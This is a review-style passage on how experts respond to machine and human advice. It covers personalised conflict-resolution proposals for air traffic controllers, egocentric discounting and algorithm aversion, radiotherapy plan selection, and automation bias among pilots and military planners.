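In MAHALO, a later European project, researchers used proposals from computer models as well as ones based on each controller's past solutions. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes experiments with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The researchers excluded two because of data errors and analysed the other 32, 18 from Italy and 14 from Sweden. Those in Italy averaged 21.3 years of experience and those in Sweden 16.5, much more than the controllers in MUFASA.

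Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand: six conflicts, six times each. The researchers then prepared three kinds of proposal. Personal proposals followed the individual controller's habits. The researchers had hoped to train a machine-learning model for each person, but 36 solutions were too few, so they identified the habits themselves from the repeated solutions. Group proposals came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions. Optimised proposals came from a program that learned to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, regardless of what controllers preferred.

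Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and asked them to respond to its proposals. Each controller saw 18 proposals, covering two conflicts, three kinds of proposal and three levels of transparency. They could accept a proposal, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject a proposal outright, so the results are not comparable with MUFASA's acceptance rates.

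| Country and conflict | Agreement ratings | How controllers usually responded |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised highest | Accepted optimised proposals unchanged and nudged the others |
| Italy, second conflict | No significant overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised above group | Accepted personal proposals unchanged, often nudged optimised ones and often nudged or turned around group ones |
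| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group above optimised | Accepted personal and group proposals unchanged and often nudged or turned around optimised ones |

Personal proposals did well in Sweden but not in Italy. The Italian results do not support Westin and colleagues' conclusion that personalisation makes an AI adviser more acceptable. In the first Italian conflict, controllers who saw only the proposed heading even rated the personal proposals as less like their own solutions than the optimised ones. The personal proposals evidently did not match what these controllers wanted. The researchers had based them on only six attempts at each conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, the direction they turned it and how far apart they kept the pair.

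The optimised proposals also differed between the two countries. In Italy they appeared 20 seconds into the run and consisted of a turn of about 15 degrees, meant to keep the aircraft 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart, depending on the conflict. In Sweden they appeared more than a minute later and were meant to keep the aircraft over 10 nautical miles apart, about twice the usual minimum of 5. Swedish controllers may have disliked the proposals because they came late and involved more separation than necessary, rather than because they were impersonal.

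### How transparency can lower acceptance

At the lowest level of transparency, the controllers in MAHALO saw only a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added a solution space display, a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds that controllers can also use to make their own plans. The highest level added a written explanation that included the proposal's target separation.

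The researchers expected controllers to respond better when given more information. They found no significant overall effect of transparency on any measure, and controllers tended to respond worse with more information. The researchers reasoned that the extra information made it easier for controllers to see how a proposal differed from what they would have done.

The crossing example shows how this could happen. The tool proposes turning the northbound aircraft 20 degrees to the left. Suppose the controller doesn't mind turning that aircraft, but normally leaves about 7 nautical miles between two aircraft. If she sees only a line on the screen, the turn looks reasonable and she accepts it. If the display also shows that the aircraft will pass 9.8 nautical miles apart, she notices that this is more than she usually leaves and reduces the turn to about 14 degrees, which is enough. The extra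 information lowers acceptance because it helps her understand the proposal better.

To look for this pattern, Westin and colleagues split each country's controllers into two halves for each conflict, according to how close their usual separation was to the one the optimised proposal aimed for. In the second Italian conflict, at the highest level of transparency, the typical controller in the closer half left the separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the further half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. In the first Italian conflict, the further half agreed with the proposal more than the closer half did when they saw only the line. With the written explanation, the further half agreed with it less than the closer half did, but this second difference was not significant.

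Comparing the two halves on seven measures, for two conflicts in each country and at three levels of transparency, takes 84 tests. Chance alone would produce about four significant results. The researchers found eleven, and in ten of them the controllers whose habits were closer to the proposal responded more favourably. This is reasonable evidence that separation distance matters to controllers, but the evidence that transparency makes it matter more is weaker.

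Lower acceptance is not necessarily a failure, because a controller who understands a poor proposal should be more likely to reject it. But 7 and 9.8 nautical miles are both safe, and a controller who changes one to the other may be spending effort on a harmless difference while other traffic needs her attention. Acceptance rates don't distinguish between these cases. A better test of transparency would include some bad proposals and count how many of them the controllers caught.

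Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, draw design guidelines from MAHALO and conclude that if a system is "doing the right thing, transparency is not required". In their scheme, the "right thing" is what the controller would have done. She may accept a proposal because it matches her own solution, but the match doesn't make it safe. If she and the tool have both overlooked a third aircraft, a display of the surrounding traffic might be the only thing that reveals it.

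### What does a copy add?

One objection to strategic conformance is that a tool that copies its user adds little and repeats her errors. Westin and colleagues accept that a tool can match a controller without making good decisions and will sometimes reproduce human mistakes. In the crossing example, suppose the controller has missed an aircraft to the south. A tool that has learned her habits will propose turning the eastbound aircraft south, as she would, and the match will make her more confident. If it proposed turning the northbound aircraft instead, she might look at the traffic again.

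A tool that copies a controller's solutions could still save her work by suggesting her usual solution before she has had time to think of it, which would help most when she is busy. Westin considers such copying most useful for problems that have no agreed best solution, where an experienced person is the best judge of quality. Conflicts between aircraft are often problems of this kind, because the shortest route does not always leave a controller the most freedom later.

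The researchers' main reply is that conformance does not have to stay high. A new tool could begin by proposing what each controller would do, then gradually move towards better solutions as she comes to trust it. Eventually it might train her by showing her approaches she would not have considered. This would make the tool easier to introduce, because controllers might otherwise refuse to use it long enough to judge it.

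None of the three projects tested this plan. Six months of agreement with a controller shows that a tool can predict her decisions, but not that its proposals are good when they differ from hers. By then, she may be accepting them out of habit. Westin warns that a tool that matches controllers' solutions could win their trust regardless of how well it performs. Before relying on this approach, researchers would need to find out whether controllers still catch bad proposals after the tool stops copying their solutions.

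Personal tools could also make teamwork harder. Controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, and their training encourages similar methods so that colleagues can understand each other's work. If each controller's tool reinforced her own habits, a colleague taking over from her might need longer to understand her plans.

Cocchioni and colleagues recommend a compromise between a tool that copies the controller's own solutions and a standard tool. They think it should look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where this is safe and practical, and explain any departure from them. They also report that controllers liked being able to alter proposals because this gave them some authority over a result they would have to answer for.

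They suggest building the controller's preferred target separation into the tool. In the crossing example, the tool would choose which aircraft to turn, and the controller's setting would determine whether the two pass 7 or 10 nautical miles apart. This setting needs far less data than a model of everything she does, and it cannot reproduce a bad choice of aircraft. It would still need a lower limit, which might have to be higher for conflicts further in the future, as in Maastricht's plans for ARGOS.

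## Do experts discount any solution that is not their own?

Air traffic controllers who rejected replays of their own solutions may have done so because they thought a machine had produced them. But people are also reluctant to take advice from other people, and psychologists have studied that much more than they have studied operators and machines. The reason matters to tool designers because a good record might win over operators who distrust machines in particular, whereas operators who undervalue every solution they did not produce would resist a colleague's plan too.

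### How far people move towards advice

In the usual experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate of the same thing and then gives a final answer. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a train dispatcher expects a broken-down train to block the line for 20 minutes. A colleague thinks it will take 40, and the dispatcher settles on 26. She moved 6 of the 20 minutes between their estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would have been 0 if she had ignored her colleague and 1 if she had adopted his figure.

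People tend to give other people's estimates too little weight, a habit psychologists call egocentric discounting. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, put the typical weight given to advice at 0.30 to 0.35. When the two people are equally well informed, a weight of 0.5, which averages their estimates, usually gives the most accurate answer. If a dispatcher and her colleague are each typically wrong by 10 minutes, and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by about 7 minutes.

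People commonly make too little use of what others know. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed five kinds of experiment and found 45 studies that showed this, and four in which people relied too much on others' knowledge. They found clear cases of underuse among Japanese and Chinese participants as well as Western ones.

The formula works for quantities, such as the length of a delay, but not for most plans. In the crossing example, the controller and the tool each solve the conflict by turning a different aircraft 20 degrees. If she averaged the two plans and turned each aircraft 10 degrees, they would be on course to collide. She has to choose one plan, so discounting advice, which makes a forecaster slightly less accurate, could lead her to reject a good proposal outright.

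### Why people favour their own answers

One standard explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. A dispatcher might estimate a 20-minute delay because the driver reported a door fault, and door faults usually clear quickly. She doesn't know why her colleague estimated 40, so her own figure seems better supported. If this were the whole explanation, a tool that gave its reasons should meet much less resistance.

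Morin and colleagues describe two findings that count against the idea that people discount advice because they know the reasons only for their own estimates. People still discount advice when they revise an estimate without being able to see the clues that led them to it. They also give too much weight to a stranger's estimate when experimenters tell them it is their own, although they never had any reasons for it. The second finding also makes it unlikely that people simply stick to the first number they thought of, because that number came from someone else.

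The controllers in the MUFASA experiment, by contrast, saw their own solutions presented as a machine's. They might have accepted fewer of them just because they didn't recognise them as their own, whether they thought a machine or another person had made them. This is a third possible reason for the rejections, besides a dislike of machines and the controllers' own inconsistency.

People do not resist all new information in this way. According to Morin and colleagues, people in advice experiments use new evidence efficiently when it doesn't come from another person. A controller might therefore respond differently to a predicted distance between two aircraft than to an opinion about which one to turn. It is less clear whether people treat a machine's answer as evidence or as somebody else's opinion.

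### Machines and people as advisers

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In one of their tasks, people estimated how US states ranked by the number of departing airline passengers, and chose whether to rely on their own estimate or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make mistakes became less willing to use it, although it was more accurate on average than they were. They were more forgiving of their own mistakes. As Logg and colleagues point out, people who had not seen any results chose the model at least as often as a human estimate, yet later writers often cited the paper as proof that people dislike machines from the start.

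Logg and colleagues tested that wider claim by giving people identical advice and changing only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. Some participants read that it was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true. People gave the advice more weight when it was attributed to the algorithm. The same happened when people forecast the popularity of songs and when they guessed how attractive one stranger would find another. Researchers who studied decision-making had predicted the opposite for the attractiveness task.

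In a further experiment with 403 people, Logg and colleagues used the airline task and asked participants to choose between an algorithm's answer and a person's before making any estimate. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own.

Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same four tasks, which were the photograph, a forecast of Tesla's sales and two forecasts about world politics. The public again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either, even on the photograph, where their training did not help. The professionals were no more accurate than the public when the advice came from people, and less accurate when it came from an algorithm.

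The loss of accuracy is the weaker part of this result because it depends on only three forecasts, one of which had a very unexpected outcome. The advice gave a 12% chance that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and this happened on 29 December. On the researchers' error score, where lower is better, the advice averaged about 0.68 over the three forecasts, while answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.5, so ignoring this advice was not obviously foolish. The finding that the professionals ignored advice from people and algorithms alike does not depend on how the events turned out.

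Clinicians have been more willing to listen to advice. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative care staff to estimate the chance that each of five cancer patients would survive two weeks. All of them then received the same advice, but half believed it came from an algorithm and half believed it came from another clinician.

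| Who made the estimates | Weight given to an algorithm | Weight given to people |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, guessing a weight (Logg and colleagues) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| National security professionals, four tasks (Logg and colleagues) | Under 0.30 | Under 0.30 |
| Palliative care staff, predicting survival (Bruun and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The clinical trial did not present the two sources of advice in quite the same way. Bruun and colleagues told one group that the algorithm was as accurate as a doctor or nurse, but did not tell the other group how accurate the clinician was. Doctors also believed that the human advice came from a nurse, while the other staff believed it came from a doctor. This difference in rank does not seem to explain the result, though, because doctors and nurses favoured the algorithm by the same margin.

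Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, tested British general practitioners using descriptions of imaginary patients and a real cancer risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave the calculator's estimate as much weight as their own, and its influence did not fall much when it differed from theirs. In an earlier interview study that Pálfi and colleagues cite, experienced doctors said they ignored this kind of advice when it conflicted with their judgement. Operators who say they would disregard a machine's advice might therefore not do so in practice.

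Not all experts, therefore, discount advice heavily, and neither of the two experiments that compared machine advice with human advice found that experts discounted the machine's more. But participants were all making numerical estimates about imaginary or distant cases, and nobody had to carry out a plan.

Two recent meta-analyses cover many more situations, mostly outside expert work. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes one by Qin, Lu and colleagues, who pooled more than 82,000 reactions to AI from 163 studies. They concluded that people prefer AI to a human only when they think it is more capable and the task does not require attention to someone's individual circumstances. On this account, a signaller may prefer his own judgement to automatic route setting because he thinks he is better at regulating trains, as all the signallers in Balfe's interviews did, and not because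 he has anything against machines.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If one person judged an AI service and another judged the human equivalent, the second would have the more favourable response about 56% of the time. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and almost disappeared in the most recent years, especially when people judged competence. It was stronger in transport and public safety, but these studies were about consumers, and a passenger's unease about a machine in control is different from a controller's doubts about a proposal she can refuse.

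### Changing a solution and making it one's own

In a 2016 follow-up paper on overcoming algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could alter its forecasts, even slightly.

This suggests a simple change to proposal tools, which is to let the controller adjust a solution. If she can only accept or reject it, she must take all of it or none. If she can adjust the turn, she can accept the tool's choice of aircraft and choose the angle herself. A small change to one aircraft's heading is easy to check, but changing one train in a tightly connected timetable could disrupt many others, so a dispatcher would need the tool to recalculate the rest of the plan.

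People might accept a forecast they have altered because they have improved it, or because it now feels like theirs. Research on innovation and on consumers partly supports the second explanation.

Managers use the phrase "not invented here" when a team rejects ideas from outside. In a 1982 study of 50 research and development teams, Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen found that teams whose members had worked together for more than about five years tended to perform worse and communicated less with people outside the team. Katz and Allen suggested that such teams come to believe they have nothing to learn from outsiders. The findings fit the idea that these teams reject outside ideas, but the study did not measure whether they turned down good ones.

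In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Norton, Mochon and Ariely studied how people value individual objects they have made, a case closer to judging a single plan. People who had folded an origami figure offered about 23 cents to keep it, while others offered about 5 cents for the same figures. The makers valued their figures almost as highly as other people valued an expert's. In further experiments, this extra value disappeared when people took apart what they had built or failed to finish it.

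Neither line of research transfers easily to a control room. A controller spends perhaps 40 seconds on a plan for two aircraft, which gives her little time to grow attached to it, and she soon sees from the traffic whether it was any good. She also has a practical reason to prefer her own plan, because she understands it and knows which alternatives she ruled out, whereas the people who folded paper knew nothing useful about their figures that a buyer did not. Controllers regularly take over a colleague's traffic and plans when a shift ends, so they can evidently work with other people's solutions when they have time to absorb them.

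Attachment seems more likely when a team has spent hours on a plan, for example when railway staff rebuild a timetable after a storm. If a tool then produced a better timetable, accepting it would mean throwing away their work. Staff might resist the tool less if it produced its timetable before they began.

### Doctors choosing radiotherapy plans

Medicine provides a rare test of this question, with complete plans and real consequences. A radiotherapy plan sets out how beams will deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing the organs around it. At the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) trained a program on the plans of 99 men treated there for prostate cancer. For each new patient, the program found the most similar earlier patients and used their plans to create a new one.

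Radiation oncologists then compared the program's plan with one made by a human specialist, without knowing which was which. They said whether each plan was acceptable and which they would choose. The researchers first did this with 50 patients who had already been treated, so the choice could not affect their care. They then repeated it with 50 similar patients who were about to start treatment, and the hospital used the chosen plan.

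The oncologists chose the machine's plan in 83% of the past cases but only 61% of the live ones, according to Ridley in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*. The share of machine plans they considered acceptable fell much less, from 92% to 86%. Hospital Healthcare reports a p-value of 0.02 for the drop in choices, so a drop this large would be unlikely if the oncologists' preferences had not changed. But with 50 patients, 61% is not clearly different from an even split, so the oncologists may have had a mild preference for the machine's plans in live cases or no preference at all.

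The oncologists did not know which plan the machine had made, so they could not have been reacting to its source unless they could recognise its work. Their responses therefore don't show that doctors stop trusting a machine when a patient's health is at stake. The oncologists were not defending their own work either, because a planning specialist had made the alternative.

McIntosh and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to a change in how the treating doctors perceived and preferred the plans. Thomas Purdie, the senior researcher, was more specific when he spoke to Borfitz (2021) for *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*. He said that when the two plans were of similar quality, doctors went back to the kind they had used before. This resembles the controllers' preference for solutions that match their own habits, and it may be sensible. A doctor who has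 watched many patients recover after one kind of plan knows something about its effects that she could not learn by comparing dose charts. She would have more reason to rely on that experience when she is responsible for a real patient.

The two groups of patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not notice, and the study did not test any of these explanations separately. The hospital adopted the program despite the drop. Ridley reports that it now provides the plans for most of the hospital's prostate cancer patients. Purdie thought it helped that doctors saw the results in their usual software and in a familiar form.

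A later study at the same hospital, *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024), found no sign of resistance. It included 61 adults and children about to have radiotherapy for brain tumours. For most patients, the oncologist compared one machine-assisted plan with two that specialists had made by hand, again without labels. Machine-assisted plans made up 34.5% of those on offer and 36.1% of those chosen. The oncologists considered 93% of the machine-assisted plans acceptable, against 94% of the manual plans.

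The oncologists also guessed which plan was the machine's, and were right about half the time, compared with about a third by chance. Tsang and colleagues did not find this difference statistically significant, but the disguise may have been imperfect. Even so, any doctors who recognised the machine's plans did not avoid them enough to affect the overall result. The study had no earlier phase with past patients, so it cannot show whether doctors would have chosen the machine's plans more often when their choice did not affect treatment. McIntosh and Purdie also took part in this study, and both receive royalties from the company whose planning software the hospital uses. A test by an independent hospital would be more convincing.

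Unlike operators, oncologists normally choose among plans that other people have made, and the planning takes days. Ridley gives a median of 118 hours for the conventional process and 47 for the machine's. These studies are therefore good evidence that experts will accept a machine's plan as readily as another person's when they have time to compare them, but they don't show how a controller would respond when she already has her own plan and less than a minute to decide.

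### When discounting is reasonable

Giving advice less than half the weight is a mistake only if the adviser is at least as good as the person taking the advice. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on how people use advice, explains the standard rule that each estimate should count in proportion to its precision. If the errors are independent and neither party is consistently too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is:

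(own typical error)² / [(own typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

If the dispatcher is typically wrong by 10 minutes and a tool by 5, she should give the tool a weight of 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. If the tool is typically wrong by 20, the weight should be 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2. A weight of 0.3 would be far too low for the first tool and a little too high for the second.

An expert may discount a tool's answer because she has information the tool lacks. Suppose a technician has just told a dispatcher that a faulty train will move in 15 minutes, while the tool forecasts 40, the average for similar faults. The dispatcher should largely ignore the forecast, even if the tool is usually accurate. An observer who saw only the two estimates might accuse her of egocentric discounting. But if the forecast already reflects the technician's message, she would be wrong to adjust for it again,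 so she needs to know what information the tool has used.

Discounting also does less harm when the operator and the tool rely on the same data, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. If the dispatcher's errors and those of an equally accurate tool have a correlation of 0.8, she would lose little by keeping her own figure, because averaging the two estimates would cut the typical error only from 10 minutes to about 9.5. If their errors were uncorrelated, averaging would cut it to about 7.

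Operators often do not know how accurate a new tool is, and a short trial reveals little about rare mistakes. If a tool makes 300 proposals without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. A control centre would need about 30,000 proposals without a serious error to be equally sure that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the same thesis, suggests that people bring a reasonable caution into experiments from ordinary life, where trusting too much can have serious consequences. A controller may be right to give a new tool little weight, even if it later proves excellent.

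The same caution can be unreasonable if she applies it only to the tool, because she does not know her own rate of rare mistakes either. Morin and colleagues discuss a model in which people who believe they are better informed than others treat disagreement as evidence that the others are wrong. This follows logically from the belief, but the model does not explain why they should hold it. A controller with 20 years' experience has better grounds for it than a student guessing the height of Mount Everest, but she still needs some check on whether she is right.

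People can learn how much weight an adviser deserves if they find out how the advice turned out. Pálfi and colleagues describe an experiment with general knowledge questions in which participants received regular feedback. Participants gave poor advisers a weight of 0.26 and good ones 0.52.

People also have some reason to react more strongly to a machine's mistake than to a person's. A tired colleague who overlooks an aircraft will probably see it next time, whereas a program with a faulty rule may make the same error whenever the same situation arises. It would be sensible to distrust the program in that situation and keep using it elsewhere if its record there is good. It is harder to defend what people did in the first Dietvorst experiments, where they gave up a model that was more accurate than they were.

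A control centre could look for these differences by asking operators to record, after each rejection, whether they had known something the tool did not, had found a fault in its plan or had simply preferred another. If operators often knew something the tool did not, the tool would need better data. If most rejections were matters of preference, other experienced operators could later compare the two plans without knowing which was the tool's. If these reviewers usually preferred the tool's plan, the original operators had probably been discounting it too heavily.

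## When do people accept a poor proposal too easily?

Some people undervalue good advice, but people also accept machine proposals they should refuse. Researchers call this automation bias, which means following a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. If trained operators are prone to this bias, their caution about proposal tools may protect them from it.

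### Rerouting flights around storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. The pilots used a computer tool to reroute an aircraft in flight when storms lay ahead.

All the pilots could draw routes on a weather map, and the computer then worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Ten pilots had only this function. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both functions, and the computer also showed them a suggested route as soon as each exercise began.

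The researchers designed one exercise so that the automatic suggestion would be poor. An aircraft had just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, and some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms, even though the storms could grow and close the gap. A western route was better, and the computer would find it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain.

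The table compares this exercise with an earlier one, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, in which the computer's route was sound:

| Version of the tool | Chose the computer's sound route | Chose the computer's poor route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Suggestion on request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The pilots in the sketching group never saw the computer's routes, so those who chose them had found them on their own.

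It is worrying that four out of ten pilots accepted a route that experienced people should have distrusted. But the comparison with the sketching group is weak, because a gap of three or more pilots between two groups of this size would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Layton and colleagues did not report a significance test for the difference.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a separate report with nearly the same title, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) covers both groups and concludes that a suggestion shown early, while people are still working on the problem, can change how they see the situation and judge the alternatives. A poor suggestion can then push them strongly towards a poor decision.

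The tool also prevented mistakes. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, pilots could pass a line of storms to the north or the south. The southern storm looked smaller, but the southern route had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than the northern route. All ten pilots who got automatic suggestions went north, as did nine of the ten who could request a suggestion.

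Only three of the pilots who could ask for a suggestion looked at the wind display in that exercise. Most of this group therefore made the right choice without checking the wind, even though the choice depended on it. If the computer had ignored the wind, these pilots would have had little chance of noticing.

### How an early proposal affects the search

One explanation for automation bias is that people stop looking for alternatives once they have a plan. This happened on the flight from Portland. Six of the ten pilots in the sketching group drew more than one route, compared with one in ten in each of the other groups. Four of them drew routes on both sides of the storms, which nobody else did.

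Sketching also made pilots look at the weather more closely. To draw a northern route, they had to choose each waypoint, so they zoomed in on the map. They saw that one leg passed close to the storm, and some began to wonder whether the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten chose a wider detour than the computer's. Of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion, 18 looked at the whole route on a national map and decided it was fine. They were right in this case, so the narrower search did no harm.

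The researchers had predicted that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts. They did not realise that this applied to the flight from Portland, because they too had not thought enough about the uncertainty there.

On the flight from Cheyenne, however, the pilots given an automatic suggestion searched more widely than the others. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the group that could ask for suggestions. Four of the pilots given an automatic suggestion still took the poor route.

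Several of these pilots had produced the western route themselves or had the computer produce it. They rejected it when they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and went back to the computer's first suggestion. A pilot in another group dealt with turbulence on a western route by flying that leg higher. One of the pilots who accepted the eastern route said afterwards that he preferred the western one.

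This looks like anchoring, in which the first option people see becomes the standard the others have to beat. The pilots rejected the western route for a single fault, but did not seem to ask what would happen if the storms beside the eastern route grew. Telling them to consider alternatives would not have helped, because they already had. They needed to examine the eastern route as critically as the western one.

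A proposal can also affect how people read the evidence. A pilot who has just seen a route drawn between two storms may see a gap on the radar where another pilot would see two storms about to merge. The 1997 paper's conclusion about how people see the situation fits this idea. But the pilots' comments as they worked mainly show that they did not think about the uncertainty, not that they thought about it and explained it away.

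Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label, because the pilots had not accepted the route blindly. They also noted that one pilot in the sketching group chose the eastern route without any suggestion. He picked each waypoint by looking at the nearest storms and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He too said afterwards that the western route was better. Having people plan for themselves therefore reduces one source of error but leaves others.

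### Military planners and a missing possibility

In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder looked for the same effect in military planning. Weasel is a program that lists the ways an enemy might have arranged its forces, given the terrain, the available intelligence and the planner's assumptions. Planners use these lists to test their own side's plans, so a missing possibility could leave them unprepared. Planners usually work under time pressure, but Hayes and colleagues do not mention a time limit in their experiment.

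Eighteen planners from the US Army and Air Force each completed three exercises. In one, Weasel left out every arrangement in which the enemy defended all possible approaches. Two evaluators with army experience scored the lists from 1 to 10.

Overall, planners produced better lists with Weasel than without it. The 13 less experienced planners improved significantly and nearly matched the five experts, whose scores did not change significantly. Even in the exercise with the omission, average quality did not fall.

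Some copied mistakes did not show up in the average. Five planners (three by another count in the same paper) repeated Weasel's omission, but only one had made it when working by hand. Three of the five were experts. These numbers are too small to show that experts copy more than others, but they are no evidence that experience protects people.

Earlier work with the flight-planning tool had suggested that people would be safer if they explored the problem before seeing the computer's answer. In the Weasel experiment, four of the five planners who repeated the omission had first made their own list. Two of the three procedures began that way, so this is about what one would expect if the order made no difference. In one of these two procedures, planners had to choose between their whole list and Weasel's, so a planner who thought Weasel's was better overall would have accepted the omission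 too.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky plan. But an omission may be harder to notice, because nothing on the screen draws attention to an arrangement the program left out, whereas a pilot can see the storms beside a proposed route.

### Telling good proposals from poor ones

An operator relies on a tool appropriately if she accepts its good proposals and rejects its poor ones. The table shows the four possible results, with the number of pilots in the automatic group who fell into each on the flights from Portland and Cheyenne:

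| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposal (Portland) | Appropriate: she saves time and effort (9 pilots) | Too little reliance: she loses a good plan (1 pilot) |
| Poor proposal (Cheyenne) | Too much reliance: she acts on a bad plan (4 pilots) | Appropriate: she avoids a bad plan (6 pilots) |

The ten pilots gave 15 appropriate responses out of 20. The one pilot who rejected the sound route probably lost little, because a wider detour was also reasonable.

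An acceptance rate combines the top and bottom rows of this table, so it doesn't measure how well people are using a tool. According to Aerospace America, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from Flyways, an AI route-planning tool, during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. If only about a third of the suggestions were worth taking and the dispatchers accepted those, they made the right choices, but if nearly all were good, they lost most of the benefit. The airline later licensed the software, so it must have thought the accepted suggestions were worth paying for.

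The same person can reject good proposals and accept poor ones because she often judges them by something other than their quality, such as how familiar they look. An air traffic controller may reject a safe turn because she would have moved the other aircraft. She may then accept a turn that matches her habits, even though neither she nor the tool has accounted for a third aircraft. Operators may also accept proposals despite their doubts, as when experienced Swedish controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, including some they disagreed with.

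Time pressure also affects how readily people accept a proposal. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which people used a highly reliable aid. When they had enough time, they tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better. The paper's own later study suggests that time pressure helps only when people are searching for something hard to find.

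The controllers in MUFASA also accepted more proposals when traffic was busy, which did no harm because all the proposals were safe. But a tool may be more likely to miss something in a complicated situation, when the operator is also busiest. She would then accept proposals most readily when they are most likely to be flawed. People who approve the actions of AI agents all day may similarly tire of checking them.

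In a 2026 experiment by Irons and colleagues, members of the public checked an AI system's answers, about 70% of which were right. By a rough estimate, of every 100 answers, people who had the full source article accepted 64 right ones and 8 wrong ones, while people who had an AI explanation accepted 69 right ones and 18 wrong ones. The explanation therefore raised the acceptance rate by 15 percentage points, but about two-thirds of the extra acceptances were mistakes.

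### When a higher acceptance rate makes things worse

Accepting a poor proposal and rejecting a good one seldom do equal harm. Suppose a train dispatcher receives 100 proposals, of which 90 are good and 10 are poor. She spends 4 minutes making her own plan whenever she rejects a proposal, and 60 minutes sorting out the trains whenever she accepts a poor one. Assume for now that her own plans are always good, and ignore the time she spends checking proposals.

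| How she responds | Good proposals accepted | Poor proposals accepted | Proposals rejected | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 60 | 1 | 39 | 216 |
| Checks quickly | 85 | 6 | 9 | 396 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Rejects half at random | 45 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 0 | 600 |

If the dispatcher checks quickly instead of carefully, her acceptance rate rises from 61% to 91%. She also responds appropriately more often, 89 times instead of 69. But she loses three more hours, because she accepts five more poor plans and each one wastes as much time as 15 rejections. She ends up almost no better off than if she had ignored the tool.

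Checking quickly would be better if she could sort out a poor plan in less than 24 minutes, or if careful checking took more than 1.8 minutes longer per proposal.

### Does hesitation protect operators?

The flight-planning experiment partly supports the view that operators are right to hesitate. The pilots who had to draw their own routes thought more about uncertain forecasts, and only one of them chose the poor route. An operator who delays accepting a plan at least has a chance to notice what the tool left out.

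Hesitation helps the dispatcher only if it leads her to reject a larger share of the poor proposals than of the good ones. Rejecting half the proposals at random is worse than rejecting all of them, because she wastes time on good plans and still accepts five poor ones. A general distrust of machines could have a similar effect. The pilots who chose the poor route from Cheyenne were cautious enough to explore several routes, but they did not ask whether the forecast might be wrong.

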